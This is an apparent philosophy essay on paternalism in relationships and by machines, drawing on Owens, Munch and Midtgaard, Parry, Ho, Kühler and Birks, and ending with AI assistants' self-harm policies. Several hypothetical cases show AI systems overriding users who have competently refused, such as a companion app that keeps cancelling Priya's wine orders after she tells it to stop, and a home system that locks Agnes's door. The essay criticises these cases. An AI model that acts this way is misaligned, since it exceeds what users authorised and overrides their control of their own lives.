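Taylor (2013), in *Shaping the Normative Landscape*, a review of Owens's book of the same name, explains Owens's account of why people would want a relationship that adds to their duties. People care about what counts as wronging them as well as how others treat them. Someone who could drop you without wronging you is less of a friend, even if he never does it. Owens (2012), in *The Value of Duty*, makes bonds of loyalty part of what is good about friendship. Friendship also stops some things from being wrong. Friends have what Owens calls "a special license for intimacy",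 so a question about your marriage that would be rude from a fellow guest at a party may be welcome from a friend.

Tsai disagrees with the argument that this licence extends to paternalism because friends have tacitly consented to it. The argument starts from the fact that consent changes what other people may do, as when a patient's agreement permits a surgeon to operate. Everyone knows that friends sometimes step in uninvited, so perhaps people agree to this when they become friends. Tsai thinks this misdescribes how friendships start. The colleagues on the bus never intended to become friends, so they can hardly have consented to the friendship, let alone to later interference. Tsai makes an exception for marriage, which people enter by consenting and promising.

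Tsai also considers the rejoinder that anyone who acts deliberately and under no pressure consents to the consequences she expects. Tsai doubts that this settles the matter, partly because it is unclear whether consent has to be communicated. A simpler reply is that expecting something is different from permitting it. A woman who walks home past a bar where she expects men to shout at her does not consent to the shouting. For the same reason, the exception for marriage supports less than it seems to, since even a solemn agreement to enter a relationship is not an agreement to everything a partner might do in it. English law once inferred from a wedding that the wife had consented to sex from then on, and few people would now defend that inference.

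Owens's account leaves room for something weaker than consent. Bennett (2015), in *A Review of David Owens, Shaping the Normative Landscape*, distinguishes obligations by how far they depend on choice. Some do not depend on it at all, some are fair only to people who have put themselves in a certain position, and some bind only people who know they are taking them on. A promise depends on choice most directly, because the promisor has to communicate an intention to create the obligation. Friendship requires no such announcement, and Bennett notes that habit can settle what a particular friendship demands. Two friends who have taken each other's car keys after parties for years may therefore have a permission to do so that new friends lack, but it does not extend to reading each other's letters.

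### A shared will

Munch and Midtgaard base the permission to interfere on what a couple have jointly committed themselves to doing. They borrow this idea from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, for whom a joint commitment is one that two or more people make together and that gives each of them rights and duties towards the others. In an example of a personal decision from Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Joint Commitment*, Jack decides to go swimming tomorrow, which commits him to going unless he changes his mind. By contrast, Gilbert (2022) argues in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* that people who are doing something together each need the others' concurrence to leave early.

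Munch and Midtgaard imagine a simple case in which Michael and Margaret have agreed to go for a walk together. If she strides ahead, he may demand that she wait. If he stumbles, she ought to help him, and he may have to accept her help if they could not otherwise go on. A stranger who noticed him falling behind would at least have to ask before helping. Margaret might have a say in whether the stranger helped, since it is her walk too.

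What people owe each other depends on what they have committed themselves to. Friends may confide in each other, but squash partners who meet only to play perhaps should not do so between games. People can commit themselves without saying so or even thinking about it. If Max starts a romance with Maxime without considering what this involves, he still must not put football practice before driving Maxime to an important medical appointment.

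Munch and Midtgaard apply this to Marc, who hides the bottle opener from his partner, Sarah. Suppose she has tried to drink less, with little success, and her drinking threatens the relationship. Both have committed to the relationship, so the commitment expresses a will that is partly Sarah's. If hiding the opener is an appropriate way to carry out that commitment, it does not simply override her will, and she has less to complain about than the stranger in the park. In terms of the earlier example, the commitment reduces the weight of autonomy against interfering, which was 7, and leaves the 6 for welfare unchanged.

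An obvious objection is that an act in line with Sarah's will is not paternalistic. Munch and Midtgaard answer by comparing two versions of the case. In what they call full compliance, Sarah knows how serious her problem is and that she needs Marc's help. They agree that hiding the opener then hardly seems paternalistic. In partial compliance, she has not realised how serious the problem is and would resist if she knew what Marc was doing. They think her drinking is still voluntary, just as many people voluntarily skip exercise without realising how bad that is for them. Sarah's individual will opposes Marc here, although the couple's shared will still supports him. Munch and Midtgaard conclude that he may hide the opener, but that doing so is still somewhat bad in the way that paternalism is bad.

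They also argue that Marc's motive determines whether he is being paternalistic, but not whether he may hide the opener, which depends on the joint commitment. If he hides it only because he is tired of putting her to bed, he is still permitted to do so, but he isn't being paternalistic because he isn't acting for her good.

The weakest part of the account is its comparison with consent. Munch and Midtgaard say that people do not offend against our autonomy when they do something in line with our wishes because we have consented. But consent protects people largely because they can withdraw it, and on Gilbert's view Sarah cannot withdraw from a joint commitment by herself. If a surgeon told a patient that her refusal today conflicted with a plan they had made together last month, we would side with the patient. Sarah's commitment may give Marc grounds to reproach her for drinking, but it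 does not follow that she wills what she would refuse. The account is more convincing when she has not actually refused and the interference is as minor as hiding an opener, which she could ask about or replace.

### What partners have agreed to

Munch and Midtgaard accept that Marc can be wrong about what the commitment covers. Sarah's few minutes a day on TikTok may annoy him, but they are unlikely to breach anything the couple have undertaken. When they are about to leave for a nightclub, Marc suggests that she wear something less revealing because he fears that men might bother her. She can reasonably object that he is treating her clothes as a shared concern. Marc has only offered advice, which is usually milder than hiding someone's things, but even a mild act can fall outside the commitment.

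Some couples might even allow each other to influence their ends. Mio is considering a career in fine arts, and her partner, Noah, thinks she would be better off as a lawyer. He would normally overstep by steering her towards law. But Munch and Midtgaard think that if the couple had committed themselves to shaping each other's values, Noah could perhaps steer or even manipulate Mio, though he could hardly apply for law classes in her name. People often want partners who will change them, but they usually want to take part in the change, and manipulation would prevent Mio from doing so.

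Choosing a relationship can also remove a permission to interfere. Munch and Midtgaard return to Lou, who is about to cross a bridge without knowing that it will not hold her. If Matthew is her partner and they are committed to each other's well-being, their relationship changes little, because even a stranger may stop her. But if they have agreed not to interfere with each other's goals, even for the other's well-being, Matthew has a reason not to stop her that a stranger lacks. Munch and Midtgaard leave open what he ought to do.

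The agreement probably does not apply to this case. Lou wants to reach the other side, and the broken bridge will stop her. Matthew can also shout that the bridge is broken, which does not interfere with her goals. The film *Leaving Las Vegas*, which Munch and Midtgaard mention in a note, is a better example. Ben has gone to Las Vegas to drink himself to death, and he becomes involved with Sera, who understands and respects his plan. If she stopped him from drinking, that would arguably be worse in one way than if a stranger did. Ben, unlike Lou, knows what he is doing, so his understanding with Sera covers the choice she would be overriding. She might still be right to stop him, but she would be going back on an understanding that a stranger never accepted.

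### Whose good it is

Jonathan Parry's account gives people more direct control over who may act for their good. LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026) summarises it as the view that competent people have a right to control how others use their good, much like their right to control how others use their bodies or property. In van Oosterum's explanation of Parry's earlier work, you use someone's good when you justify what you do by saying it would be good for her. If you borrow a neighbour's bicycle without asking, you wrong her even if you return it in better condition. Parry thinks you can similarly wrong someone by benefiting her.

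In the talk *Why Paternalism is Wrong (When it is Wrong)*, Parry (2024) described this wrong as benefiting people against their will. LSE's summary of the 2026 account describes the wrong as benefiting them without adequately consulting their will, which covers more cases. For example, Sabina did not go against Ernest's will when she secretly paid off his debts, but she did not consult him either. Marc also did not consult Sarah before he hid the opener.

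On this view, a relationship could license interference because people can let particular others act on their good as a reason, just as they can lend a bicycle to one neighbour and not another. Sarah might allow Marc to keep drink away from her. If she later competently refuses his help, he can no longer justify hiding the bottle opener on the grounds of her health. He could still refuse to keep wine in the house because living with a drinker makes him miserable, since that reason concerns his own good. This account describes permissions between partners better than the idea of a shared will does, because it explains how Sarah can withdraw Marc's permission without ending the relationship.

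Like other versions of exclusion, the account has trouble with Tom, the disappointed young man in van Oosterum's example. Van Oosterum considers a defence based on Owens's distinction between wronging someone and acting wrongly. If you break a promise to a friend in order to help an accident victim, you may wrong your friend without acting wrongly. But there the victim's needs justify breaking the promise, whereas the obvious justification for stopping Tom is his own good, which, on Parry's account, Tom has ruled out.

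### The adoption analogy and the dilemma

Ho compares befriending a machine to adopting a child, where parent and child have reasons to look after each other only once the parent has chosen to adopt. A machine's human-relative reason would likewise depend on its owner's approval. Ho infers that the owner is willing to let the machine interfere, and concludes, "Clearly, this is not paternalism."

One can put the argument as a dilemma:

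1. If a person has not chosen a relationship with a machine, it has no human-relative reason to interfere with her.
2. If she has chosen one, she has accepted its interference, which is therefore not paternalistic.
3. So human-relative reasons never justify paternalism by a machine.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but a machine might still have other reasons to act paternalistically, such as the person's welfare.

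The second premise is false, as the adoption analogy helps to show. Suppose a man adopts a baby girl. Forty years later he keeps climbing onto the roof to clear the gutters, and she hides his ladder because she is afraid he will fall. He chose the relationship, and it gives her a reason to look after him. He can still object that she is being paternalistic, and it would be absurd to reply that he accepted this by adopting her. In Ho's analogy, the owner corresponds to the father and the machine to the daughter. So choosing a relationship with a machine would not amount to accepting its interference.

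Ho's own example of the disloyal husband and the loyal friend also counts against the premise. The wife presumably chose both. If choosing them meant accepting their interference, neither could treat her paternalistically.

Ho's remark about doctors has a similar problem. Ho says that someone's trust in a doctor does not give the doctor a reason to override that person's autonomy about their health, unless they choose to be her patient. But becoming her patient does not give her such a reason either. Even if Bob, the patient in Groll's example, chose his doctor with great care, she may not insert a feeding tube after he has competently refused it.

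Ho's premise conflates accepting a relationship with accepting a particular act. A man might grow fond of his household robot, and even tell it to remind him about his diet, without agreeing that it may lock the fridge tonight. He could agree to that in advance, but only by agreeing to something like locking the fridge, not just to the robot's company.

Munch and Midtgaard's case of partial compliance raises the same problem for Ho. Suppose Sarah lives with a robot instead of Marc, treats it as a companion and has asked it to help her drink less. The robot hides the bottle opener, and she would resist if she knew. If a relationship with a robot can license interference as one with a human can, the robot may be acting within the arrangement she chose, but its act is paternalistic because she opposes it. Munch and Midtgaard would look for a paternalistic motive, which Ho's machines lack, but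 Dworkin's definition, as Ho quotes it, does not require one.

Ho could reply that the machine has its reason only while Sarah approves of what it is doing. This would save the premise but make the conclusion trivial, because the reason would then support only interference that she already accepts. Such a reason would also be a strange human-relative reason, since Charlie's reason to show concern for Jane does not disappear when she rejects his concern.

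The conclusion may still be true for a different reason. If only beings that can show regard have human-relative reasons, a machine without feelings has none, whatever its owner chooses. The adoption analogy obscures this because a baby will normally grow up to care about her parents. Someone could choose just as freely to adopt a doll, but the doll would never have a reason to look after him. If a person's choice does permit a machine like Ho's to interfere, it doesn't do so by making the machine a participant.

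### Party or instrument

One possibility is that the person and the machine make a joint commitment. Munch and Midtgaard describe a commitment as a mental state that reflects an exercise of the will, and they quote Gilbert's view that a joint commitment exists only once both parties have expressed their readiness. Ho's machines have no will, so an "I'm ready" message on a screen wouldn't express the machine's readiness, though it might express the designer's.

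Löhr (2022), in *Robot rights in joint action*, argues that we have reason to ascribe entitlements to robots we collaborate with, even if they are not sentient. Chess offers some support for this. If you play against a computer, moving twice in a row is cheating, and it is natural to say that the computer is entitled to its turn. But you wrong nobody by closing the laptop halfway through the game, whereas you would owe a human opponent at least an apology for walking out. The computer's entitlement is part of the rules of chess and does not oblige you to keep playing.

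Gilbert's condition about leaving early makes it even harder to treat the machine as a full party. Suppose a woman arranges to go running with a robot every morning. If they had a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense, she could not stop a run early unless the robot concurred. Nobody should want a machine that works this way. Even if she owed the robot her cooperation, this would not entitle it to force her to keep running for the sake of her health.

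It makes more sense to treat the machine as an instrument of the person's own earlier decision. Its permission to interfere then comes from her, and it needs no human-relative reason. But people's own decisions, like Jack's decision to go swimming, normally bind them only until they change their minds. If a machine holds someone to a decision she now rejects, there must be something about the original decision that makes it still count.

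### A guide dog that refuses a command

Trainers teach guide dogs to disobey commands that would put their handlers in danger. Suppose a blind woman at a kerb hears no traffic and tells her dog to go forward. An electric car is approaching almost silently, and the dog stays where it is.

The woman authorised the dog to refuse when she chose to work with one trained to do so. She does not know about the car, so she cannot have approved this particular refusal, but she approved refusals of this kind, and they are part of why she wanted the dog. The permission came from her, although the trainers taught the dog how to refuse. A stranger's equally well-trained dog would not have her permission to take her by the sleeve, though she would probably be glad if it did so when a car was coming.

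A guide dog's handler can revoke the arrangement by giving the dog up, or by leaving it at home and using a cane. If the dog refuses to go forward at a kerb, she cannot make it move, but she can let go of the harness and walk on alone. The dog's refusal withholds help from her but does not otherwise restrain her.

The refusal is hardly paternalistic, because she has accepted refusals like this one, wants to cross safely, and does not know about the car. Even if she had not accepted such refusals, stopping her would only be soft paternalism. The refusal also tells her that something may be in the way.

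Now suppose she has heard the car and correctly judges that she has time to cross. The dog cannot tell that she knows about the danger, so it still refuses to cross. She knew dogs have this limitation, and she may have accepted some needless refusals for the sake of the useful ones. But if the dog pulled her back from the kerb, it would be interfering with an informed choice. Her decision to use a guide dog probably does not cover that, because she wanted help with what she cannot see and can judge the rest for herself.

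The dog may well be devoted to her, which is why Ho would place it closer to a friend than to a robot, but its permission to refuse does not depend on that devotion. If a guide robot without feelings stopped at the same kerb under the same arrangement, she would have no more reason to object than she does with the dog. Unlike the dog, the robot could also tell her that a car is coming from the left and ask whether she still wants to go. If she says yes, she is making an informed choice, and the permission she gave for hidden dangers no longer covers a refusal. The robot might still have to refuse for the driver's sake, but that would not be paternalism.

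### An instruction to ignore one's later self

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs them to let him go. An instruction to block one's own later choice is called a Ulysses contract.

Suppose Nora loses money on betting sites late at night. In June she sets her phone to block the sites after eleven o'clock for six months, using a setting she cannot override. One night in October she tries to place a bet, and the phone blocks the site.

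Nora authorised the block much more exactly than the blind woman authorised her dog's refusal. She chose the sites, the hours and the number of months, and she decided that her later objections should not count. Ho's second premise fits this case best, because Nora accepted the interference itself and not just a relationship. Her resistance in October does not show that she never accepted it, since she set up the block because she expected to resist. If she is overcome by a craving, the block is not paternalistic, because it carries out her own judgement about how to run her life rather than someone else's.

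It is harder to say whether she should be able to revoke the instruction. Suppose that in October her gambling is under control and she calmly decides to put five pounds on a friend's horse. Changing her mind would normally be enough to end a decision of her own. Someone could reply that in June she also decided that a change of mind should have no effect, but it does not follow from her trying to do this that she had the power to do it.

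Parry compares a person's good with her body and her property, and the two comparisons lead to different answers about whether choosing a relationship can license interference. People can give up control of their property for a time. If Nora lets her house for six months, she cannot move back in after four just because she misses it. But people keep more control over their bodies. If a patient agrees to a procedure and then competently tells the doctor to stop, the doctor must stop as soon as it is safe, whatever the patient signed.

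The comparison with property seems right for Nora's phone, because the block is a temporary, minor inconvenience and she can still walk to a betting shop in the morning. But it would be alarming to apply the same reasoning to a machine that could hold her down and inject her with a drug she now competently refuses, even if she had asked it to do so in June. The more an arrangement controls Nora's body and movements, the stronger the case for letting her end it whenever she is competent to decide.

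Nora could ask a friend to do the phone's job. Suppose Ivo promises her in June to keep her bank card until December, whatever she says. As Taylor explains, Owens holds that a person who receives a promise must be able to release the person who made it. So when Nora asks for the card in October, she seems to release Ivo, and the promise is useless just when she needs it. One solution is to say that a craving makes her unable to release him. Another is to treat the arrangement as a joint commitment, which Nora cannot end without Ivo's agreement.

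Either solution requires Ivo to use his judgement, which the phone cannot do. He can see whether Nora is calm or desperate, and he can give her the card if she needs it for an emergency. Ulysses's crew could likewise have untied him if the ship had started to sink. But Ivo might also keep the card from her when she is calm, because he disapproves of betting. That would be paternalistic, since he would be relying on his own view of her good. The phone is less likely to interfere in this way, but it will enforce the block even when that is plainly pointless.

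A block that Nora could cancel with a day's notice would avoid most of these problems. It would stop her from acting on a craving that passes overnight but let her act on a settled change of mind. She would still have to accept the terms in advance. It would be paternalistic for the phone to keep the block in place after six months because its software predicted that she would relapse, since she never agreed to that.

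### A companion app told to stop

Suppose Priya talks to a companion app every evening and has given it access to her shopping account. She tells it about her drinking and asks it to look out for her. It begins to cancel her wine orders, and she says nothing about this for several weeks. Then, when she is sober and has thought it over, she tells it to stop. She still talks to it every evening.

Priya authorised the app to use her account and asked for help in general terms. She probably never authorised it to cancel orders, and her silence is weak evidence that she did. Habits can settle what friends may do to each other because each friend notices how the other responds and can adjust. But Priya may not have known that there was a setting she could change.

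Owens's account gives another reason for doubt. According to Taylor, Owens thinks obligations such as those of friendship depend on established customs and practices. Most people know roughly what guests owe their hosts, but they have no comparable understanding of what they take on by befriending an app. Priya therefore could not have known that her evening conversations with the app might give it permission to control her shopping.

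She has now revoked whatever she authorised. She did not fix a period, as Nora did, or tell the app to ignore later objections, and she can change the arrangement without its agreement. If the app cancels her next order, it interferes with a competent choice without her consent. This is paternalism, because the only defence is that the interference is good for her.

Priya's case is also a counterexample to the dilemma on Ho's own terms. If choosing a relationship gives a machine a human-relative reason, the app still has one, because Priya has kept the relationship she chose. But she has not accepted the interference, so the app would have a human-relative reason to act paternalistically.

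On the invented weights from earlier, if Priya treated the app as a mere tool, it would have to leave her orders alone, because 6 for welfare is less than 7 for autonomy. Because she has befriended it, it could overrule her by 8 to 7. It would be strange for her to lose some control over her own life by being friendly to software. More plausibly, the friendship gives the app no extra reason to overrule her, and her choices permit it to do only what she has asked.

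Telling the app to stop may mean less if Priya does it at midnight after a bottle of wine. If she had explicitly asked it to refuse late orders when she was drunk, and to ignore her if she argued, she would be in much the same position as Nora. A vague request to look out for her is not such an instruction, and the app cannot treat it as one afterwards. It might still be right to hold the order until morning, because a very drunk person's choice may not be voluntary enough. But a shopkeeper who had never met her could refuse to serve her for the same reason, so the justification would not depend on her having chosen the app.

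## Machines that act for companies, carers and states

A company built the app that cancelled Priya's wine, and someone there decided that it should act on what users told it about their drinking. If those people meant well, perhaps the cancellation expressed their concern for Priya. This suggests an objection to Ho's whole argument. People design and deploy machines to help others, so a machine is their surrogate and whatever it does expresses their goodwill. Any paternalism by machines would then be human paternalism, and it would not matter that the machine itself lacks a human-relative reason.

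### Goodwill at one remove

Ho accepts that people can express care through the machines they deploy, which is why Ho thinks gratitude and resentment should be directed at those people. But the objection also depends on the claim that it makes no moral difference whether someone does a thing personally or has a machine do it, which Ho finds implausible.

Ho imagines a father who buys the best care robot available to bring up his daughter in his place, and the robot behaves just as a loving father would. The daughter could still reasonably feel that her father does not love her enough, because he spends so little time with her. Even if he loves her and thinks the robot is a better parent than he is, she may not feel his love through it. Unless he has a good reason for not looking after her himself, he ought to learn to do it better. Ho adds that using a surrogate can be a sign that someone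 wants to withdraw from a relationship.

This is convincing about fathers. A father owes his daughter his company, and he cannot provide that by sending a substitute, because he would be delegating the relationship itself. Strangers owe each other much less, and a machine can sometimes provide what they do owe. Suppose Jane falls on the stairs and Charlie, who has a broken leg, sends over the robot carrying his shopping to help her up. Jane would thank Charlie, and he would have done what his reason to show concern required, since he delegated only the lifting.

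Ho's exception for fathers with a good reason is also important. Suppose the girl's mother is dead, her father works at sea for half the year, and no relative can take her. Without a robot, nobody would stop her from playing in the road. Ho prefers a human carer only when other things are equal, and here no human carer is available. Noel and Amanda Sharkey, whom Ho cites, conclude that leaving children almost entirely to robots is undesirable, but it could still be better than leaving them alone. However, one should check that the robot isn't the cause of the father's absence. If he takes longer voyages because he has bought it, Ho's complaint applies again.

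A child sometimes needs somebody to overrule her, so her being alone is a reason for the robot to do it. The same is not true of adults. Imagine Agnes, who is 82, lives alone and has a clear mind. Her daughter, who lives abroad, has installed a system that keeps the back door locked when the steps are icy. Agnes knows about the ice and wants to go out and feed the birds. Without the system nobody would stop her, but she hasn't asked anyone to. Her living alone is a good reason to install something that calls for help if she falls, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to overrule her.

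The surrogate objection fits Agnes's case quite well. Her daughter chose the rule with her in mind, and Agnes can ring her to argue about it, so this is human paternalism carried out with a lock. The objection fits less well if the lock is a default setting and nobody at the company has heard of Agnes. The engineers may wish all their customers well, but their goodwill towards her is weaker than her daughter's. And if the system learned to lock the door from data about other old people's falls, perhaps nobody chose the rule.

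### When the app picks the interference

Kühler (2021), in *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps*, argues that in cases like the last one the AI system itself is the paternalistic party. Kühler has in mind health apps that learn, which compare a user's data with a large database, compute which behaviour would benefit her most, and influence her by whatever methods tend to work. Engineers do not choose the particular interferences, so Kühler thinks we can no longer trace the paternalism back to them.

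Kühler starts from a wording of Dworkin's definition that requires the paternalist to act on a belief about the other person's good. To meet it, an app would have to satisfy four conditions:

1. It interacts with the user intentionally.
2. It has a notion of what is good for her.
3. It interferes with her liberty or autonomy.
4. It does so without her consent.

An app has no intentions, so Kühler loosens the first condition to cover goal-oriented behaviour. It also has no concept of the good, but its programmers give it a measurable pattern that counts as health, and it behaves as if that pattern were its view of the user's good. Kühler treats this as enough to meet the second condition.

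The third condition applies to machines without being loosened. A program linked to other devices can physically stop people from doing something, as when a car will not start for a drunk driver. It can also influence a choice without stopping anyone. For example, an app that detects a likely food intolerance may leave an ingredient out of every recipe and shopping list it suggests, so the user may never think of buying it.

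Installing an app does not mean consenting to everything it does, just as befriending a robot would not mean consenting to everything the robot does. So the condition about consent, which looks like the hardest to meet, can still be met when the user installed the app. Kühler adds that people cannot consent to influences they know nothing about.

A reviewer suggested to Kühler that the real paternalist might be a health insurer that compels its customers to use the app. Kühler compares this with parents who tell an older child to watch a younger one. An older child who takes scissors away from the younger one is acting paternalistically too, even if the interference ultimately comes from the parents. There may also be no insurer, since the app could come with the phone.

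The comparison does not quite support the conclusion. An older sister has her own affection for her brother and opinion of his skill with scissors, so she is a paternalist in the ordinary sense. Her case shows that delegating can create a second paternalist when the delegate has a mind. Whether an app can be one too depends on the loosened conditions. Those are reasonable if we want to describe what happens to the user, who loses the same options whether or not anyone had a belief about her.

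They are less useful if we want to know who must justify it. Kühler says that the app cannot justify the idea of health it applies, because it cannot take part in a debate about reasons and because the idea came from outside the app. It also cannot distinguish between health as an end and health as a means to something else, since it has no other goal to compare health with. Kühler thinks society has to debate what such apps should count as health, and how much health matters compared with the other things people want.

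People still have a decision to justify when the choice of interference is automated. Suppose an app wrongly infers that a woman cannot tolerate wheat and quietly removes bread from her shopping list. Although nobody at the company made a decision about her bread, people there decided to let the software remove food from lists without telling customers, and she can ask them to defend that.

Sahlgren and Laitinen, in *What does it mean for AI systems to respect human autonomy?*, argue that machines have no duties, so responsibility falls entirely on their designers. A pushy salesman, a fallen tree and a broken delivery robot can all block your path on a walk, but only the salesman has a duty to let you pass. There are still standards for how machines ought to be, just as a clock ought to show the right time, and designers ought to build machines that meet them. One such standard is that an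 AI system should not interfere with a person's decision about what is best for her, though other considerations can override this standard.

If that is right, a question about designers' reasons replaces Ho's comparison between a person's reasons and a machine's. Designers are people, so they have human-relative reasons towards the users of what they build. But this supports the surrogate objection less than it seems to. A reason to show Agnes concern is not obviously a reason to lock her in, just as Charlie's concern for Jane did not entitle him to haul her to her feet.

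A designer who wants to help Agnes without overruling her needs a way to tell helping from overruling. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) offers a formal model based on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's capability approach, which focuses on what people are actually able to do and be. In the model, *x* stands for a person's resources, *c* for her characteristics, such as strong legs, and *s* for the conditions of her society. If she uses her resources in way *f*, she obtains a combination of activities and states *b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*). Her freedom, *Q*, is the set of all combinations she could obtain by choosing different resources or different ways of using them.

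Suppose Agnes's legs weaken and she can no longer use her two-storey house safely. A handrail lets her use the upper floor again, which enlarges *Q*. The locked door removes from *Q* every combination that includes feeding the birds on an icy morning. It might also protect many future options by preventing a broken hip, so comparing the size of *Q* before and after does not settle whether the lock helps her. London and Heidari add that real assistance must help someone advance the plans that matter to *her*, and they warn that well-meant help can otherwise become unjustified paternalism or domination. They also reject the assumption that one scale can measure every part of a life. By their standard, the handrail is assistance. The lock would be assistance only if staying mobile until spring mattered more to Agnes than feeding the birds, and she has already made clear that it does not.

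### The state as a precedent

Many people accept some paternalism from states, even though states have no feelings. A police officer's fine for not wearing a seat belt is equally valid whether or not the officer cares about the driver. If a neighbour who truly cared about the driver started fining her, she would refuse to pay. So an institution without feelings can sometimes be better placed to interfere than a person who has them. Ho can accept this, because other reasons can outweigh a human-relative one, but it suggests that goodwill is a small part of what justifies interference on a large scale.

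Tsai argues that people object to a government's paternalism mainly because it takes away choices, and to a relative's mainly because it shows distrust. This is partly because a relative singles them out, but also because governments and friends use different means. A friend can hide your cigarettes or refuse to drive you to the shop, but only a government can ban cigarettes under threat of prison. Tsai admits exceptions. Suppose a patient agrees to one treatment and refuses another, and the doctor gives him the refused one while he is under anaesthetic. This is institutional paternalism, but the patient's complaint is that the doctor should have trusted him to decide.

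A company's machine can be objectionable both because it affects many people at once and because it singles someone out. Its default setting might lock a million back doors on the same cold morning, giving it a reach closer to a law's than a friend's. If it also acts on Agnes's own record of falls, she can object to being singled out.

Birks (2021), in *Sex, Love, and Paternalism*, asks whether the same principle should govern states and private people. Many philosophers hold that it is impermissible to act paternalistically towards someone's informed and competent decision against her will, however much it would benefit her. Birks calls this the Anti-Paternalism Principle. It seems right when applied to states, and also when applied to a person who secretly swaps the sugar in your tea for a low-calorie substitute.

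Birks then describes a man who is in love with a woman. She enjoys his company but will never love him, and she has often told him so. He keeps seeing her, hoping she will change her mind. Eventually she stops answering his messages so that he can move on. She is acting for his good, against his will, because she believes her judgement is better than his. The principle forbids this, but it seems permissible and may even be what she ought to do.

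Defenders of the principle need to explain how she differs from the person who swaps the sugar, and Birks rejects several attempts. The man is not incompetent, because if love made people incompetent, couples in love could not validly agree to marry. He is not uninformed, since he knows his chances are tiny, like someone who buys a lottery ticket. She might have a special duty to him because he loves her, but such a duty would seem to let her hypnotise him into a better career too.

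Another attempt is to say that she only withholds something. Birks replies with the example of a person who sees you looking for your melatonin gummies and doesn't tell you where they are, because he thinks they are bad for you. His silence seems paternalistic too. If withholding never interferes with autonomy, the autonomy account cannot explain what is wrong with his silence. If it always does, people constantly wrong one another, because everyone fails to satisfy countless wishes that others have. Birks concludes that these cases are a further reason to drop the principle and accept that a large enough benefit can sometimes justify paternalism.

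Birks mentions a simpler difference but passes over it too quickly. The man has no claim on the woman's company, which is hers to give, whereas you do have a claim to decide what goes into your own tea. Birks grants that she may have a right to choose whom she sees, but says people can act wrongly within their rights. That is true, but it does not show that she acts wrongly. Birks also concedes that the argument may fail on Dworkin's definition, which requires interference with liberty or autonomy. The case therefore gives us little reason to trust states with more power, though it does suggest that withholding one's own help is easier to justify than changing something that belongs to someone else.

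### What licenses an institution

The state's procedures might justify its paternalism even if its goodwill does not. Birks discusses public reason liberalism, the view that laws need a justification that takes some account of what the people affected believe and value. A ban on fatty food might fail this test for someone who prefers a short life full of pleasure to a long one without it.

Actual states rely on less demanding safeguards. Voters can replace the legislators who pass a seat-belt law. The law is public, so a driver can know in advance what will get her fined. The police officer has to stay within the law, and if the driver thinks he didn't, she can go to court, where someone other than the officer decides. Similarly, the law in many countries sets out when a psychiatric hospital may stop a suicidal patient from leaving, and the patient can ask a court or tribunal to review the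 decision. People hope the doctor cares about the patient, but the hospital's authority does not depend on it.

The company that locks Agnes's door has few of these safeguards. It may publish its rules, which at least gives her warning, but it also writes them, applies them through its own software and handles her complaint itself. Unlike a citizen dealing with the state, she can cancel her subscription. That helps her next month but will not open the door this morning, and it achieves little if every supplier uses the same default. Courts can also hold a company liable when its product hurts someone, but they are more likely to hear about a lock that trapped somebody in a fire than about one that kept an old woman from her birds.

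If the company replaced the lock on Agnes's back door with a kind warden, he would have a human-relative reason to care about her, but no more authority than the lock to keep her indoors. A hospital's machine that acted under a statute, with a tribunal to review what it did, might be easier to justify than the company's warden. Ho's comparison varies only who acts, so it cannot show how much these institutional differences matter. They seem to matter a good deal more than the difference between the warden and the lock.

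### What AI assistants do when a user seems at risk

AI companies already have rules for intervening when users may harm themselves. Suppose Leo, an adult, tells OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT that he wants to die and asks for instructions.

ChatGPT should refuse. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, describes such requests as a direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm. The model should normally obey users, but for some categories of request it must refuse or give a "safe completion", an answer that leaves out the dangerous part. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and that the company does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously, citing respect for human autonomy as one reason. If the model behaves as intended, it does not itself weigh Leo's welfare against his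 wishes. OpenAI did that when it drew up the categories, so the surrogate objection is strongest here.

The refusal may not be paternalistic. Leo loses nothing that was his, just as the man in Birks's example had no claim on the woman's company. Birks also discusses a boxer, Bruno, who is beating Mike so badly that Mike will be seriously injured if they go on. Mike demands that they continue. Birks thinks Bruno is not being paternalistic if he refuses mainly because he does not want to be the one who injures Mike. A company can refuse for a similar reason, or for a less noble one. OpenAI's goals include both preventing serious harm and maintaining its "license to operate". Leo cannot tell which goal is behind the refusal, but a company need not rely on his welfare alone to justify declining to help him kill himself.

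ChatGPT also redirects users. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), it shows local crisis helplines, may encourage people to contact emergency services or someone they trust, and may suggest a break after extended use. Leo can ignore these prompts, so they limit him very little, though he might find them patronising if they appeared every time he sounded sad.

Anthropic worries about that kind of reflex. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them. Their example of what can go wrong is a rule to "always recommend professional help" on emotional topics. If Anthropic trained Claude to follow this rule even when it did not serve the person, Claude might learn to care more about covering itself than about the person's needs. Askell and Carlsmith mostly prefer good judgement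 to fixed rules, but they admit that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify. Relying on judgement therefore puts a user with a complaint at a disadvantage, because it is much harder to show that a machine used poor judgement than to show, for example, that a driver was wearing her belt.

It can also be hard to know whose judgement is behind a machine's interference. As Askell and Carlsmith explain, Claude gives weight to instructions from Anthropic, from businesses that build on it, and from users. Suppose Kühler's health insurer builds a coaching app on Claude, and the app warns a customer about her drinking. The warning might come from the insurer's instructions, from Anthropic's guidelines or from the model's own reading of the conversation. The insurer may care about her, and it also saves money if she stays well. She would need to know where the warning came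 from to decide whom to argue with.

The most intrusive thing ChatGPT can do for Leo is involve someone else. Since May 2026, OpenAI has let adults name one other adult as a trusted contact, who has a week to accept. If automated systems detect that Leo may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells him that OpenAI may notify his contact. It encourages him to get in touch first and suggests ways to start the conversation. A small team of trained people then reviews the case, which OpenAI tries to finish within an hour. If the reviewers are seriously concerned, OpenAI sends the contact a short message to say that self-harm has come up and ask them to check in, without giving any details of the chat.

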